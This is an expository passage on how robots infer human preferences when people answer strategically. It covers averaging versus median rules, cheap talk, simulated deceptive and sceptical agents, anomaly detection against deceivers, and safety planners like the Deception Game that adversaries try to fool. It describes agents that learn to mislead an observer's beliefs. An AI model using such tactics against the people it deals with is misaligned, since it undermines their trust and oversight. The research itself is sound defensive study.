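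Milli and Dragan give a small example in which better prediction goes with worse inference. One model matches the frequency of every reaction exactly, yet gives the true types less probability than a cruder model does. This happens because the robot's starting odds treat two types as equally likely, although one supplies twice as many of the observations, and the cruder model's error happens to cancel that mistake. An engineer who improved the response model without correcting the starting odds could see the same effect.

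The participants thought they were teaching a person, and the robots only analysed the recordings afterwards. Someone who could watch a robot draw the wrong conclusion might correct it, or might teach differently from the start. The results are a reason to be careful about relying on a detailed theory of how people teach, but none of the participants wanted the learner to fail.

### Two people who want different speeds

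Interests often overlap only partly. Suppose Ana and Ben are walking behind a robot that carries their equipment, and it asks each of them how fast to go on a scale from 0 to 10. The question is the probe, and each person's preferred speed is their type. The robot's response model is that people state what they want, and the robot moves at the average of the two answers. Ana wants 4 and Ben wants 8.

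If both are honest, the robot moves at 6. Ana notices she can bring it down to exactly 4 by answering 0. Ben replies by answering 10, which brings it up to 5. Ana still wants to go slower and Ben faster, but answers can't go below 0 or above 10, so neither can gain by changing their answer and they stay there. The robot moves at 5 and infers that Ana wants to stand still and Ben wants top speed.

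Ben is worse off than he would be if both were honest, since the robot is now 3 units from his preferred speed instead of 2. He can't fix this alone, because an honest answer from him would bring the speed back down to 4.

Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, proved a general version of this result. It covers any number of people whose satisfaction falls as the average moves away from their favourite in either direction. Their answers always lead to a single outcome. Everyone who wants more than that outcome gives the highest possible answer, and everyone who wants less gives the lowest. Only people whose favourite is exactly the outcome may answer anything in between. If four people want 2, 4, 6 and 8, two answer 0, two answer 10, and the robot again moves at 5. People with different favourites give the same answer, so the robot could at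 most learn from each answer whether that person wants to go faster or slower than 5.

Someone whose preference is near the middle of the scale may even answer on the wrong side of the midpoint. If Ana wanted 7 and Ben wanted 9, Ben would answer 10 and Ana would answer 4, which brings the average to 7. A robot that took her answer literally would infer that she wanted a pace slower than the midpoint, when she wants a faster one.

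The speed of 5 is a reasonable compromise between 4 and 8, so the robot's false beliefs may go unnoticed while both people are there. But they cause problems when the robot uses them for something else. For example, if Ben goes home and the robot sets its speed from its record of Ana's wishes, it will stop.

### Taking the median instead

The robot can get the same speed from honest answers by taking the median instead of the average. It adds a fixed answer of 5 to the two it receives and uses the middle of the three. If the honest answers are 4 and 8, the median is 5.

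Ana can't gain by exaggerating. If Ben answers 8, for example, the speed will be between 5 and 8 whatever she says. If her answer falls in that range, the robot uses it; otherwise, it uses whichever of 5 or 8 is closer. An honest answer therefore gets her the speed in that range closest to what she wants. The same reasoning works for any answer Ben might give, so she doesn't need to guess what he will say.

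Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, showed that rules of this kind are the only ones that meet three conditions: honesty is always a best answer, the rule treats everyone alike, and it never chooses a result when another would be better for someone and worse for nobody. Each such rule takes the median of people's answers and a smaller number of fixed answers. Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021), in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness*, call the fixed answers phantom voters.

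With two people, the designer can add one fixed answer and choose its value. A fixed answer of 5 favours neither end of the scale. With a fixed answer of 0, the robot always moves at the slower of the two preferred speeds, which might suit a robot that carries something fragile.

Under this rule, Ana gains nothing by exaggerating, but often she loses nothing either. If she answers 0 while Ben answers 8, the robot moves at 5, as it would if she had answered honestly, but its belief about her is wrong. One repair is to draw the fixed answer at random after both people have replied. If the draw is 2, Ana gets 4 by answering honestly and 2 by exaggerating, so exaggeration now carries a risk. The drawback is that the speed depends partly on chance.

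The median rule also requires each person to have a single favourite speed and to like other speeds less the further they are from it. Drivers near a merging car may not have such preferences. A driver could be happy with a speed that puts them well ahead of the car or well behind it, and dislike only the speeds that keep them alongside.

### Whether people answer like this

Voting experiments give a fairly good idea of what people do under the two rules. In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2021), 120 people in groups of five divided 100 units of money among three public projects. Each person was assigned a favourite division and paid more the closer the group's result came to it. In half the sessions, the result was the average of the five proposals. In the rest, it was the median for each project, rescaled so the three amounts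 added up to 100.

Under averaging, people mostly made extreme proposals when it was easy to see that this would benefit them. None of the 288 group results under averaging matched what honest proposals would have produced, compared with 39 of 288 under the median rule. Because of the rescaling, honesty is not always best even under the median rule. Of the 39 matching results, 37 came from the two sets of favourites for which everyone answering honestly was an equilibrium. In the other two sets, one member of each group could have gained from a carefully chosen lie, but the lie was hard to work out and nobody found it.

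People whose favourite was the median mostly proposed it. Others often misreported their favourite when an honest answer would have left them no worse off, as Ana's answer of 0 illustrates. A median rule would probably help a robot more with making good decisions than with forming accurate beliefs about each person.

Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris (2023), in *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation*, studied a seemingly simpler remedy, discarding extreme answers before averaging. They found, both in theory and in an experiment, that people kept exaggerating unless the rule discarded nearly everything except the middle. Judges outside the laboratory do seem to respond to trimming. Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, in *Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism*, analysed 29,383 evaluations by experts from different countries and found that the experts favoured their compatriots more in panels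 that kept the extreme scores. Unless the panels differed in some other way, part of this favouritism was probably deliberate, because unconscious favouritism should not depend on how the organisers combine the scores.

This is solid evidence that people distort their answers when they can see how doing so will help, but it is indirect evidence about robots. The voters knew the formula, whereas someone who deals with a learning robot usually has to discover how it uses her answers. Puppe and Rollmann's participants played the equilibrium strategy less often when it was harder to identify. This suggests that strategic answers are most likely when a robot's rule is simple and its effects are easy to see, as with a car that backs off whenever a driver accelerates.

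### How much an interested party's words can convey

The median rule settles a conflict between two people. When the conflict is between a person and the robot, the robot has to decide how far to believe her. Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied a similar problem in *Strategic Information Transmission*, where a sender knows something a receiver needs to know, but the two want somewhat different decisions. Economists call this *cheap talk* because the message costs nothing to send and nobody can check it.

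Suppose a worker knows the best speed x for a robot with a particular load, while the robot knows only that x is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. The robot aims to travel at x, but the worker is paid per trip and prefers x + 1. If the robot took her report at face value, she would report x + 1. A robot that expected this would subtract 1, so she would report x + 2, and the robot would have to subtract 2. She would have a reason to exaggerate further after each correction, so no rule for recovering x exactly from her report can last.

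A vague one can. Let "slow" mean that x is below some boundary a, and "fast" mean that it is above. On hearing "slow" the robot travels at the middle of the lower range, a/2, and on hearing "fast" at the middle of the upper range, (a + 10)/2. The code lasts if a worker exactly at the boundary doesn't mind which word she uses. Her preferred speed, a + 1, must then lie halfway between the robot's two speeds:

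a + 1 = [a/2 + (a + 10)/2] / 2

This gives a = 3, and the robot travels at 1.5 or 6.5. A worker whose load suits a speed below 3 prefers 1.5, and a worker whose load suits a speed above 3 prefers 6.5, so neither has a reason to lie.

Sobel and Crawford proved that under standard assumptions, the sender in every equilibrium reveals only which interval the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) later repaired a faulty step in the proof that such equilibria exist. Under some further assumptions, more information gets through when the two sides' interests are closer. For example, three words could carry distinct meanings if the worker wanted only half a unit more than the robot, but if she wanted 2.5 units more, her answer would tell the robot nothing.

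A robot that knows about the conflict is less informed but isn't deceived. When it hears "fast", it correctly concludes that x is between 3 and 10. A robot that takes the answer literally has a more precise belief that is wrong by up to one unit.

The literal robot may also be the better choice. If it does what the worker asks, it travels at x + 1, or at 10 when x is above 9, and is off by 0.95 on average. With the two-word code, the average error is 1.45, and the worker is worse off as well. In this example, taking her requests literally works better than the most informative code until she wants about 2.9 units more than the robot does. The designer has to keep the robot from correcting for her bias, because once it starts subtracting from her requests, she will start inflating them.

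Unlike cheap talk, accelerating towards a nudging car is risky, and a hurried driver may be more willing to take that risk than a flexible one. Acceleration can therefore remain evidence of how hurried a driver is, even though every driver would like the car to retreat. This difference in willingness disappears as the car becomes more cautious and accelerating carries little risk for anyone.

### Hiding what the observer will use later

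People may also hide the truth because of what the observer will do with it next time. In the standard example, a factory beats its production target, the planners raise next year's target to match, and the managers learn to hold output back. Economists call this the *ratchet effect* because the target moves up easily and rarely comes down.

A car that remembers individual drivers could create the same incentive. Suppose a flexible driver loses 1 point by making room and 5 points by accelerating to keep the car out, because accelerating is unpleasant and slightly dangerous. If the car forgets her after each encounter, she should make room. But suppose the car remembers her as flexible if she makes room and merges in front of her every morning from then on, while it leaves alone any driver it remembers as hurried. Making room today then loses her 1 point now and another on every later morning.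 If she expects to meet the car at least five more times, she loses less by accelerating at the first nudge.

The hurried drivers accelerate anyway, so the car learns nothing from the first reaction. This can happen before anyone has learned from experience, if drivers already know how the car will use what it learns.

Memory gave the car some protection against drivers who change their habits, but here it therefore gives drivers a reason to mislead the car. A driver who understands how the car uses its record has reason to do this from the start, especially if they will meet many times. The car could promise not to take advantage of flexible drivers, but once it knew that a driver was flexible, merging in front of her would be its best move. She would have little reason to believe the promise unless something forced the car to keep it.

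### A buyer who knows that the seller is watching

Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) simulated a short version of this problem in *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences*. A buyer in a T-shaped corridor walks to an apple in one arm or an orange in the other, and eats it. A seller knows both distances and sees which fruit she chose. It then sets a price for each fruit, and she buys one. Her values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices. Her payoff from each fruit is its value to her minus the steps she walked or the price she paid.

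The simulations start with a naive buyer, who picks the better option at each stage and doesn't think about the seller. An ordinary seller assumes she is naive and applies Bayes' rule. If she walks eight steps for the apple, the seller concludes that she values it at 8 or more and charges slightly less than 8. This seller is like a robot with a fixed model of how people respond.

A strategic buyer considers what the seller will infer from her choice before she moves. Suppose the apple is one step away and the orange nine, and she values the apple at 0.5 and the orange at 9.5. Counting each step as a loss of 1, the orange would leave her 0.5 ahead and the apple 0.5 behind, so a naive buyer would lean towards the orange. But if she takes the orange, the seller will charge her about 9 for the next one. Taking the apple leaves her 1 worse off now but leads the seller to infer that she values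 oranges less, so she pays less later. She also adjusts her choices in closer cases. When the apple is seven steps away, she tends to choose it only if she values it at about 7.5 or more. The seller expects a cutoff of 7, so it underprices the apple.

Alon and colleagues' buyer deceives because she maximises her total reward and accurately models how the seller thinks, not because they programmed her to. They measured the effect by the mutual information between her values and her first choice, the same quantity that a probing robot maximises when it looks for the largest expected information gain. The strategic buyer lowers this information considerably, especially when one fruit is close.

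A sceptical seller expects the buyer to bluff. When the apple is one step away, the seller learns nothing from seeing her take it, because a strategic buyer would take it whichever fruit she preferred. The seller therefore ignores the choice and sets the two prices equal. When she walks past a nearby orange to reach a distant apple, the seller treats the choice as strong evidence that she prefers apples, because faking that preference would require a much longer walk.

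A still more sophisticated buyer, who expects a sceptical seller, manages only minor tricks, mainly when the fruits are at similar distances. In this setting at least, the contest mostly ends after one round of deception and one of scepticism.

That is encouraging for designers, because each extra level of reasoning about the other's reasoning makes the computation much harder. Earlier research that Alon and colleagues cite estimated that people reason about 1.6 levels deep on average. But each simulated agent assumes that its partner reasons exactly one level below it, which is nearly true in most of these encounters, whereas a robot in traffic doesn't know whether the next driver is naive or strategic.

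### The cost of too much suspicion

In *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (2024), Alon, Schulz and colleagues tested what happens when an agent overestimates its partner. In each of 12 rounds, a sender proposes how to split one unit of money, and a receiver accepts or rejects the offer. If the receiver rejects it, both get nothing.

A simple sender offers less after an acceptance and more after a rejection. An ordinary receiver infers this and rejects offers until they reach about half. It also accounts for senders that make offers at random, with whom rejection is pointless because nothing influences their offers.

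A deceptive sender takes advantage of this. A simple sender would open with an offer of zero, so the deceptive one opens with an offer between 0.1 and 0.4. The receiver concludes that the offers are random and accepts any that meet its minimum. The sender then drops to the smallest offer the receiver will accept. A sceptical receiver recognises the deception and does better by pretending, in turn, to be harder to please than it is.

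When the sceptical receiver met the simple sender, it was expecting a trickster who imitates randomness. The simple sender's low opening offers didn't look like such a trick, so the receiver took them for genuinely random and accepted most of them. Each acceptance kept the offers low, and the receiver rejected so few that it never learned rejection would have raised them. The ordinary receiver would have pushed the same sender's offers up to half. Scepticism also made the receiver slower to recognise a sender that really was random, which took five rounds on average instead of two.

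The car that always retreats has a similar problem, but its model is too simple for the person, whereas the sceptical receiver's is too elaborate. Alon, Schulz and colleagues (2023) likewise report in *Between Prudence and Paranoia* that overly sophisticated agents lose trust and reward. In *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) show that an agent can be on guard without outthinking a deceiver, since it can notice that something is wrong without understanding the trick.

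All of these agents are programs. The simulations show that deception and excessive suspicion can both arise from ordinary reward-seeking, but not how often either would occur between a person and a robot. The 2024 paper on paranoia proposes experiments with people as the next step.

If a nudging car ignores accelerations because drivers may be bluffing, its belief about whether a driver is hurried stays at even odds. With the penalties used earlier, it will still retreat, and bluffers will still get their way. If it instead treats accelerations as bluffs and holds its position, it will sometimes do so against a driver who really is hurried, and the penalty for that is 20 times the penalty for giving in to a bluff.

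## Detecting a bad fit and planning for the worst case

A car could treat an acceleration as a possible bluff only when it has evidence that its response model doesn't fit the driver's behavior. If it can't tell whether the model fits, it can use *worst-case planning*, choosing actions that stay safe whatever the driver does within stated limits.

### Widening predictions when the model fits badly

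Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, added a check of fit to the noisily rational model by multiplying the person's reward by a number β:

P(action | state, θ) = exp(β · R_θ(action)) / Σ exp(β · R_θ(a))

R_θ is the total reward that a person of type θ can expect after taking the action. When β is zero, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the person becomes more and more certain to take the best action.

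Researchers usually treat β as a measure of how rational a person is, but Fisac and colleagues treat it as the robot's confidence in its own model, because someone who looks irrational may want something the model leaves out. After each action, the robot uses Bayes' rule to update its belief over about ten possible values of β. It gives older evidence less weight, because a model that fitted well a minute ago may not fit now. When low values of β become likely, the robot spreads its predictions over more of the places the person could go and keeps further away from the person.

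The method was tested on recordings of 16 people walking a total of 48 paths across a room, with a simulated drone flying through the same space. In some recordings, the person walked around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about. The drone that updated its confidence almost always kept a safe distance. Two drones with fixed confidence, one high and one low, came closer to the person and took longer to arrive. In other recordings, people walked to two destinations on the drone's list and then to a third that was missing from it. All three drones kept similar distances, but the one that updated its confidence arrived several seconds sooner.

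The method assumes that people don't react to the robot, and the walkers couldn't have, because the drone existed only in a later simulation. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to people who do react. In its model, a driver is either a follower, who takes the robot car's plan as given, or a leader, who expects the robot car to adjust to hers. The robot car infers her role and β together. If she behaves like a follower, its safety monitor stops guarding against movements a follower would be very unlikely to make. If neither role explains her driving, β falls and the monitor goes back to guarding against anything her car could physically do. On recordings of real traffic, this monitor was less conservative than one that always assumed the worst case.

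The leader role nearly describes a driver who exploits the car, because a leader counts on the car to give way. But Tian and colleagues' car already has a reward function for the driver and only has to infer her role, whereas a car that nudges drivers to find out what they want doesn't have that function in advance.

### A learned habit that looks like a good fit

The confidence check works on some drivers who have adapted. In the earlier example, the car's model predicts that hurried drivers accelerate at 80 per cent of nudges and flexible drivers at 20 per cent. If a flexible driver has learned to accelerate at half of them, neither type fits her, but a β of zero fits exactly. After about 13 nudges, her reactions would typically be 20 times as likely under a β of zero as under either type's usual predictions. The car would then stop swinging between near certainty that she is hurried and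 near certainty that she is flexible.

The check fails if she has learned to accelerate at 90 per cent of nudges. The model gives a hurried driver the usual 80 per cent chance of accelerating when β is 1 and a 90 per cent chance when β is about 1.58, so the flexible driver looks like a hurried one who is even more consistent than usual. If she accelerates at nine of ten nudges, the record is 27 times as likely under "hurried" with β at 1 as it is with β at zero, so the car becomes more confident in its model even though it is wrong about her.

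A better alternative hypothesis would help, but slowly. Suppose the car also considers the hypothesis that drivers have learned to accelerate at exactly 90 per cent of nudges. On average, each nudge adds about 0.037 to the log-likelihood ratio for this hypothesis over "hurried", which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence found earlier. A likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 against the model requires a total of ln 20, or about 3.0, which takes about 80 nudges of this driver. If the car nudges her once every working morning, that is 16 weeks.

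The car can do much better if it met her before she adapted and recognises her now. Suppose she makes room at eight of the first ten nudges and then accelerates at nine of the next ten. Neither fixed type explains this record well. Even if the car has no idea when she switched, the record is at least 300 times more probable if she went from accelerating at 20 per cent of nudges to 90 per cent than if she was "hurried" throughout. But the record is nearly as probable if she used to be flexible and has become hurried. The car can therefore tell that she has changed, but not whether her preferences changed or only her habits.

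### Comparing many drivers

The mistake is much easier to see across many drivers. If half of all drivers are hurried and half are flexible, the model predicts that half will accelerate the first time the car nudges them. If 90 per cent do so because they already know this software, the average evidence against the model from each new driver is

0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37

This is ten times what another nudge of the same driver provides. Reaching a ratio of 20 to 1 now takes about eight first encounters, which a fleet of cars that shares its data could collect in minutes.

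The difference comes from what the car can adjust to make its model fit the behavior. It can explain repeated acceleration by a single driver by inferring that she is hurried. If a succession of new drivers all accelerate, it would have to infer that nearly all of them are hurried, which contradicts the odds it started with.

But those starting odds could be wrong too, because there may be more hurried drivers than the engineers assumed, especially at rush hour. Even if every driver were hurried, the model would predict acceleration at only 80 per cent of first nudges, so a rate of 90 per cent would eventually rule this explanation out. Distinguishing 90 per cent from 80 per cent takes about 80 drivers, the same as the number of nudges needed with one driver. If only 70 per cent accelerated, however, a population with five hurried drivers for every flexible one would match the rate exactly,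 and no number of first encounters could separate the two explanations.

Nudging each driver a second time can help distinguish a mixture of two driver types from a habit that everyone has learned. If there are two types, drivers who accelerate at the first nudge should be more likely to accelerate at the second. If everyone has learned the same habit, the first reaction doesn't help predict the second. When 70 per cent accelerate, it takes about 110 drivers, each nudged twice, to favour the learned habit over the mixture of types by 20 to 1. That is too many for one car to test in a morning, but easy for a fleet. This is a direct test for pooling, but it would miss cases where all drivers had adapted and the types still behaved differently.

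### Noticing a deceiver without understanding the trick

These tests check for a habit that many people share. Detecting a single partner who deliberately misleads the robot requires a different kind of monitoring. An interactive partially observable Markov decision process (IPOMDP) models an agent that is uncertain about what other agents want and believe. Alon and colleagues built the *ℵ-IPOMDP* (aleph-IPOMDP) for an agent whose opponent reasons more deeply than the agent's model allows.

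The agent runs two checks on every type in its model. One tests whether the opponent's sequence of actions is typical of that type. For types that choose each action independently, the agent compares how often each action has occurred with how often the type should produce it. For types whose actions depend on the history, the agent simulates many sequences the type might produce and compresses them with gzip, a file-compression program. Repetitive sequences compress more than varied ones. The opponent's real sequence fails the check if it compresses much more or much less than the simulated ones.

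The other check compares the agent's total reward so far with the rewards it earns in simulations against that type. This catches deceivers whose individual actions look plausible, because a deceiver who gains at the agent's expense must eventually leave the agent with less reward than it expected. Once a type fails either check, the agent rules it out for the rest of the encounter. When no types remain, the agent stops using its beliefs and switches to a defensive policy. If one side's gain is the other's loss, it picks the action with the best worst-case result. If both sides can benefit from cooperation, it refuses to cooperate from then on, even though this hurts it too.

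Alon and colleagues tested the mechanism in the repeated-offer game described earlier, where a deceptive sender imitates a random one so that the receiver will accept very small shares. The sender knew exactly how the mechanism worked. It still pretended to be random, but it now had to vary its offers and make enough generous ones to keep the receiver's total within the expected range. With one pair of settings, the ratio of the sender's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 per cent.

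No single pair of settings was best against every sender. Strict settings led the receiver to reject offers from senders that really were random, which lost it money it could have earned by accepting those offers. Some settings also cut its earnings from one kind of deceptive sender by more than half, because that sender provoked a breakdown once honest-looking offers stopped being worthwhile. Another kind, which aimed to keep more for itself, refused to deal with the receiver unless the settings were lenient.

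In a second game, one player bluffed about which of two payoff tables was in use, and a deeper-thinking opponent saw through the bluff and won 2 points a round. With the mechanism, the bluffer noticed that its opponent's choices were atypical, stopped bluffing and played safe. Both players then earned nothing, which was better for the bluffer, who had been losing.

A nudging car would face the same problem with false alarms. If it flagged any driver who made room no more than once in ten nudges, it would catch 74 per cent of the drivers who have learned to accelerate at 90 per cent of nudges, but also 38 per cent of the truly hurried drivers who behave exactly as the model predicts. Comparing rewards wouldn't help much either, since a car that has inferred that a driver is hurried already predicts that she will usually refuse to make room.

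The car also has no good way to refuse to cooperate. The receiver can punish a sender by giving up a few coins, but a car that held its position to punish a driver would risk a crash.

### What a person could make the robot believe

Monitoring takes time, and the robot has to stay safe in the meantime. In *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021) asked how long learning could take and what the robot could end up believing. They treated the robot's learning rule as a *dynamical system*, meaning something whose state changes over time according to a fixed rule. Here the state is the robot's belief together with the person's position, and each action the person takes changes that state, including the belief.

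Engineers use *reachability analysis* to work out which states a system can reach and how soon. Applied to a robot's learning rule, it gives the shortest and longest time a person could take to bring the robot's belief to a chosen level. The calculation works backwards from that level, finding at each step the human action that would bring the belief there fastest or delay it longest.

Bajcsy and colleagues planned a robot car's left turn across the path of an oncoming car whose driver might go straight or turn. Guarding against both possibilities throughout is safe but slow. A *contingency plan* guards against both at first, then branches into a separate plan for each. The branch must come late enough for the robot car to infer which plan it needs, so they set it at the longest time the car could take to become 90 per cent confident of what the driver will do.

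In simulation, a plan that branched after a third of a second led to collisions when the car started with even odds or a wrong belief. Branching at the calculated time kept an average gap of at least 0.54 metres between the cars, compared with 0.73 metres when the plan guarded against both possibilities throughout. When the car started with even odds, branching at the calculated time left it an average of 3.4 metres from its destination, rather than the 6.9 metres that resulted from guarding throughout.

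They also calculated how quickly a robot using Fisac and colleagues' method could discover that its model was wrong. In a simulated bookshop, the robot assumed that a pedestrian was heading for the door. Even if she moved in the most revealing way, the robot needed between 0.9 and 2.7 seconds to become 90 per cent sure that the model didn't explain her movements. It took longest when she started in a cramped corner, where every route around the shelves could also lead to the door. It also took longer if the robot was initially confident in its model. These are best-case times, so a robot that relies on noticing a bad fit must be able to stay safe for at least that long.

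The same calculation produces the paths that help or hinder the robot most. To reveal her destination quickly, a person veers towards it early, and to hide it she walks in a zigzag.

Each reaction to a nudge changes the nudging car's odds about the driver's type by a factor of four, and 90 per cent confidence requires odds of 9 to 1. Starting from even odds, any driver can therefore make the car 90 per cent confident in either type by reacting the same way to two nudges. A driver who alternates between accelerating and making room can keep it below that level forever, so there is no upper limit on how long the car might take to become confident.

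To get a finite answer, Bajcsy and colleagues limit the person to actions that are reasonably likely given her true goal. In the left turn, each action must have a probability of at least 0.27. The response model gives a flexible driver a 20 per cent chance of accelerating, so with the same limit she could only make room. The analysis would then guarantee that the car will identify her after two nudges. But if she has learned to accelerate, two nudges make the car 94 per cent confident that she is hurried. The guarantee depends on the response model because the model determines which actions the analysis includes.

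### The Deception Game

Bajcsy and colleagues' analysis covers a robot that learns by watching. *Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended it to a robot whose own actions affect what it learns and whose opponent may try to confuse it. In the paper's main example, a self-driving car approaches someone crossing a highway, who may be a pedestrian or a Segway rider. A pedestrian can move at up to 2 metres per second either way across the road, while a rider can move at up to 8, but in only one direction. The car has to get past without hitting the person or leaving the road.

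A fully robust planner guards against both types at all times, so it must leave room for a Segway even when the person has been walking for several seconds. The Deception Game lets the car set a type aside once its probability falls below a threshold ε and consider it again if the probability rises back above ε. At each moment, the opponent may take any action possible for at least one of the remaining types.

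The planner works with a joint state z, made up of the physical positions x and the car's belief b. Leaving out the requirement to reach a destination, it solves

V(z) = min { g(x), max over the car's actions of min over the opponent's allowed actions of V(z′) }

Here g(x) is a safety margin that is negative in a crash, and z′ is the joint state after both sides act. V(z) is the smallest margin the car would ever have if it played as well as possible against the most harmful opponent allowed. If V(z) is zero or more, the car has a strategy that keeps it safe.

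Because the state includes the car's belief about the person's type, the opponent can manipulate that belief as well as attack the car. It may behave ambiguously for a few seconds so that the car can't rule out any type, and then act as the type the car is least prepared for. The planner accounts for this, and it probes only when learning the person's type would help the car stay safe and reach its destination. In one simulation, the person alternated between moving like a pedestrian and moving like a rider. The car steered left, which drew the person into a movement that only a pedestrian could make, and then passed safely on the right.

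The guarantee assumes that the opponent never takes an action possible only for types the car has set aside. Hu and colleagues call this the *inference hypothesis*. They tested it in a simplified version of the crossing, where a computer can solve the equation accurately. The table gives the results of 1,000 simulated trials. The threshold was 0.2, and in the trials that broke the hypothesis, the person could act like types with a probability as low as 0.05.

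| How the car plans | Failures, hypothesis met | Average time | Failures, hypothesis broken | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes the most likely type | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% | 4.54 s |
| Contingency plan | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% | 5.13 s |
| Fully robust | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% | 6.26 s |
| Deception Game | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% | 4.81 s |

The contingency planner also drops unlikely types, but it doesn't plan for the possibility that they will come back. When the hypothesis held, the Deception Game was as safe as the fully robust planner and 1.5 seconds faster. When the hypothesis didn't hold, the Deception Game was barely safer than the contingency planner, with 33 failures against 37. Nearly all of its safety advantage over that simpler method therefore depends on the hypothesis being true.

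A more realistic version of the crossing, with nine possible destinations for the person, has 18 dimensions and is too large to solve exactly. Hu and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate the solution, so none of the resulting planners has a proven guarantee. Against a deceptive opponent who respected the hypothesis, the Deception Game failed in 5.7 per cent of trials and the robust planner in 22.3 per cent. When the opponent could break the hypothesis, the Deception Game failed in 36.4 per cent and the robust planner in 8.1 per cent. The robust planner stayed safer by hardly moving, and it either crashed or ran out of time in 84 per cent of those trials.

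The person in these tests was a program trained to cause trouble. Against a simulated person who walked towards a destination with some random variation, the Deception Game failed in 0.5 per cent of trials, the lowest rate of the four planners. Most people would behave more like this walker than the trained adversary, so the 36.4 per cent measures how badly the method can break and is not a forecast.

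Hu and colleagues also tried a car that predicts traffic with a large neural network trained on Waymo's recordings. An adversarial driver could change the network's predictions dramatically with small, inconspicuous movements, so replacing a simple response model with a sophisticated predictor doesn't remove the problem.

### Staying safe with a false belief

The Deception Game protects the car from a crash but doesn't reward it for inferring the person's intent correctly. An opponent can keep the car's belief near even odds for the whole encounter, and the planner still succeeds if the car gets past.

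The nudging car can therefore stay safe even when it is wrong about a driver. Suppose it can set a type aside when that type's probability falls below 0.05, and its engineers assume that only hurried drivers ever accelerate hard. When a flexible driver accelerates gently three times, the car's probability that she is flexible falls to 0.015. The car wrongly sets "flexible" aside, but it stays safe because it guards against hard acceleration, which she would never attempt.

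The dangerous case is again the hurried driver who lets the car in so that she can overtake it. After she has made room three times, the car rules out "hurried" and stops guarding against hard acceleration. If she then accelerates hard at a junction, she violates the inference hypothesis. The car may consider that type again within a few observations, but by then it could already be in her path. A lower threshold for ruling out types would keep the car guarded for longer, and at zero the planner becomes fully robust.

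When drivers learn how a car behaves, planning fully for the worst case can encourage the behaviour that made the car's beliefs wrong. Such planning makes the car more cautious, and drivers are more tempted to push in front of a cautious car, as at the four-way stop.

A robot that never takes a safety risk need not be easy to beat. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Safety into Competence*, measure how easy by a policy's *exploitability*:

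exploitability = value of the game − the policy's payoff against its most damaging opponent

The value of the game is the payoff that a perfect player could guarantee. A policy with zero exploitability has no weakness for an opponent to target.

Wu and colleagues' four-legged robots play a game in which each tries to cross the other's line. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first train a *safety filter*, a program that overrides an action only when it would lead to a failure, by pitting it against an adversary that tries to make the robot fail. They then train the robot to win with the filter switched on, so it learns tactics that work within the filter's limits. In simulated matches, robots trained this way won more often than those trained by eight other methods. They also had the lowest exploitability, but the researchers measured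 this against the strongest opponent they had, and a cleverer one might find weaknesses they missed. On real hardware, the robot also feinted past a human opponent to score.

Wu and colleagues prove that a perfect filter leaves the robot with no exploitable weakness, as long as both players take only actions that are safe whatever the other does. The proof doesn't cover a driver who goes first because she is sure the car will stop, since her move is safe only if she is right. The game also has a winner and a loser, and the robot doesn't need to know what its opponent wants. A car in traffic, however, shares an interest in avoiding a crash with every driver it meets, and it loses time whenever it misjudges a flexible driver.

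### How long a safety certificate lasts

The inference hypothesis is a strong thing to ask of real people, and the neural networks that make the Deception Game practical can also be wrong. Hu (2026), in *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference*, drops both assumptions and measures how often the whole system fails. He simulates N encounters, counts the k that end unsafely, and looks for a failure rate ε high enough that so few failures would be very surprising:

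Σ (from i = 0 to k) C(N, i) · ε^i · (1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ 0.00001

The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer failures if the true failure rate were ε, where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i encounters out of N. When this probability is this small, Hu can state with 99.999 per cent confidence that the true rate is no higher than ε.

In 20,000 simulated highway crossings, the car failed 438 times, which certifies that it stays safe in at least 97.34 per cent of encounters. By far the largest source of risk for this car was the person doing something that its inference had wrongly ruled out. This happened in 475 crossings, and 338 of them (71 per cent) ended unsafely, compared with about 0.5 per cent of the others.

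Hu's remedy is to predict when the inference will fail. He trained a classifier on a million simulated starting situations, and it flagged about 5 per cent of new ones as untrustworthy. In those, the car would hand control to a human driver or switch to a more cautious filter. In 20,000 further trials that began in situations the classifier had not flagged, the car failed 107 times, and the inference had gone wrong in 101 of those failures. The certified rate rose to 99.21 per cent.

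The certificate applies to encounters with one simulated adversary whose strategy never changes. Hu argues that a less aggressive person would usually be no more dangerous, which is plausible for people who aren't trying to mislead the car. He also assumes that neither side's actions change the overall mix of encounters, which he notes may not hold when the car's behaviour strongly influences people's.

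Drivers who learn about the car change that mix. In Hu's first set of trials, the inference failed in 2.4 per cent of crossings. If people learned to surprise the car in 10 per cent of crossings, and each kind of crossing stayed as dangerous as before, the car's failure rate would rise from 2.2 to 7.6 per cent, nearly three times the certified limit. Hu points to newer statistical methods that allow for such shifts. A fleet operator could also track how often the inference fails on the road and withdraw the certificate if the rate rises, but would have to record harmless surprising actions as well as crashes.

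## Modelling how the person learns about the robot

Drivers who learn about the car distort its beliefs less if its response model allows for learning. The simplest way to do this is to add the hypothesis that the driver "has learned that the robot retreats". In the example with hurried and flexible drivers, suppose the car gives this a starting probability of 0.2, whichever type she is, and assumes that anyone who has learned it accelerates at 90 per cent of nudges. Drivers who haven't learned it respond as in the original model. After three accelerations, the car compares four possibilities:

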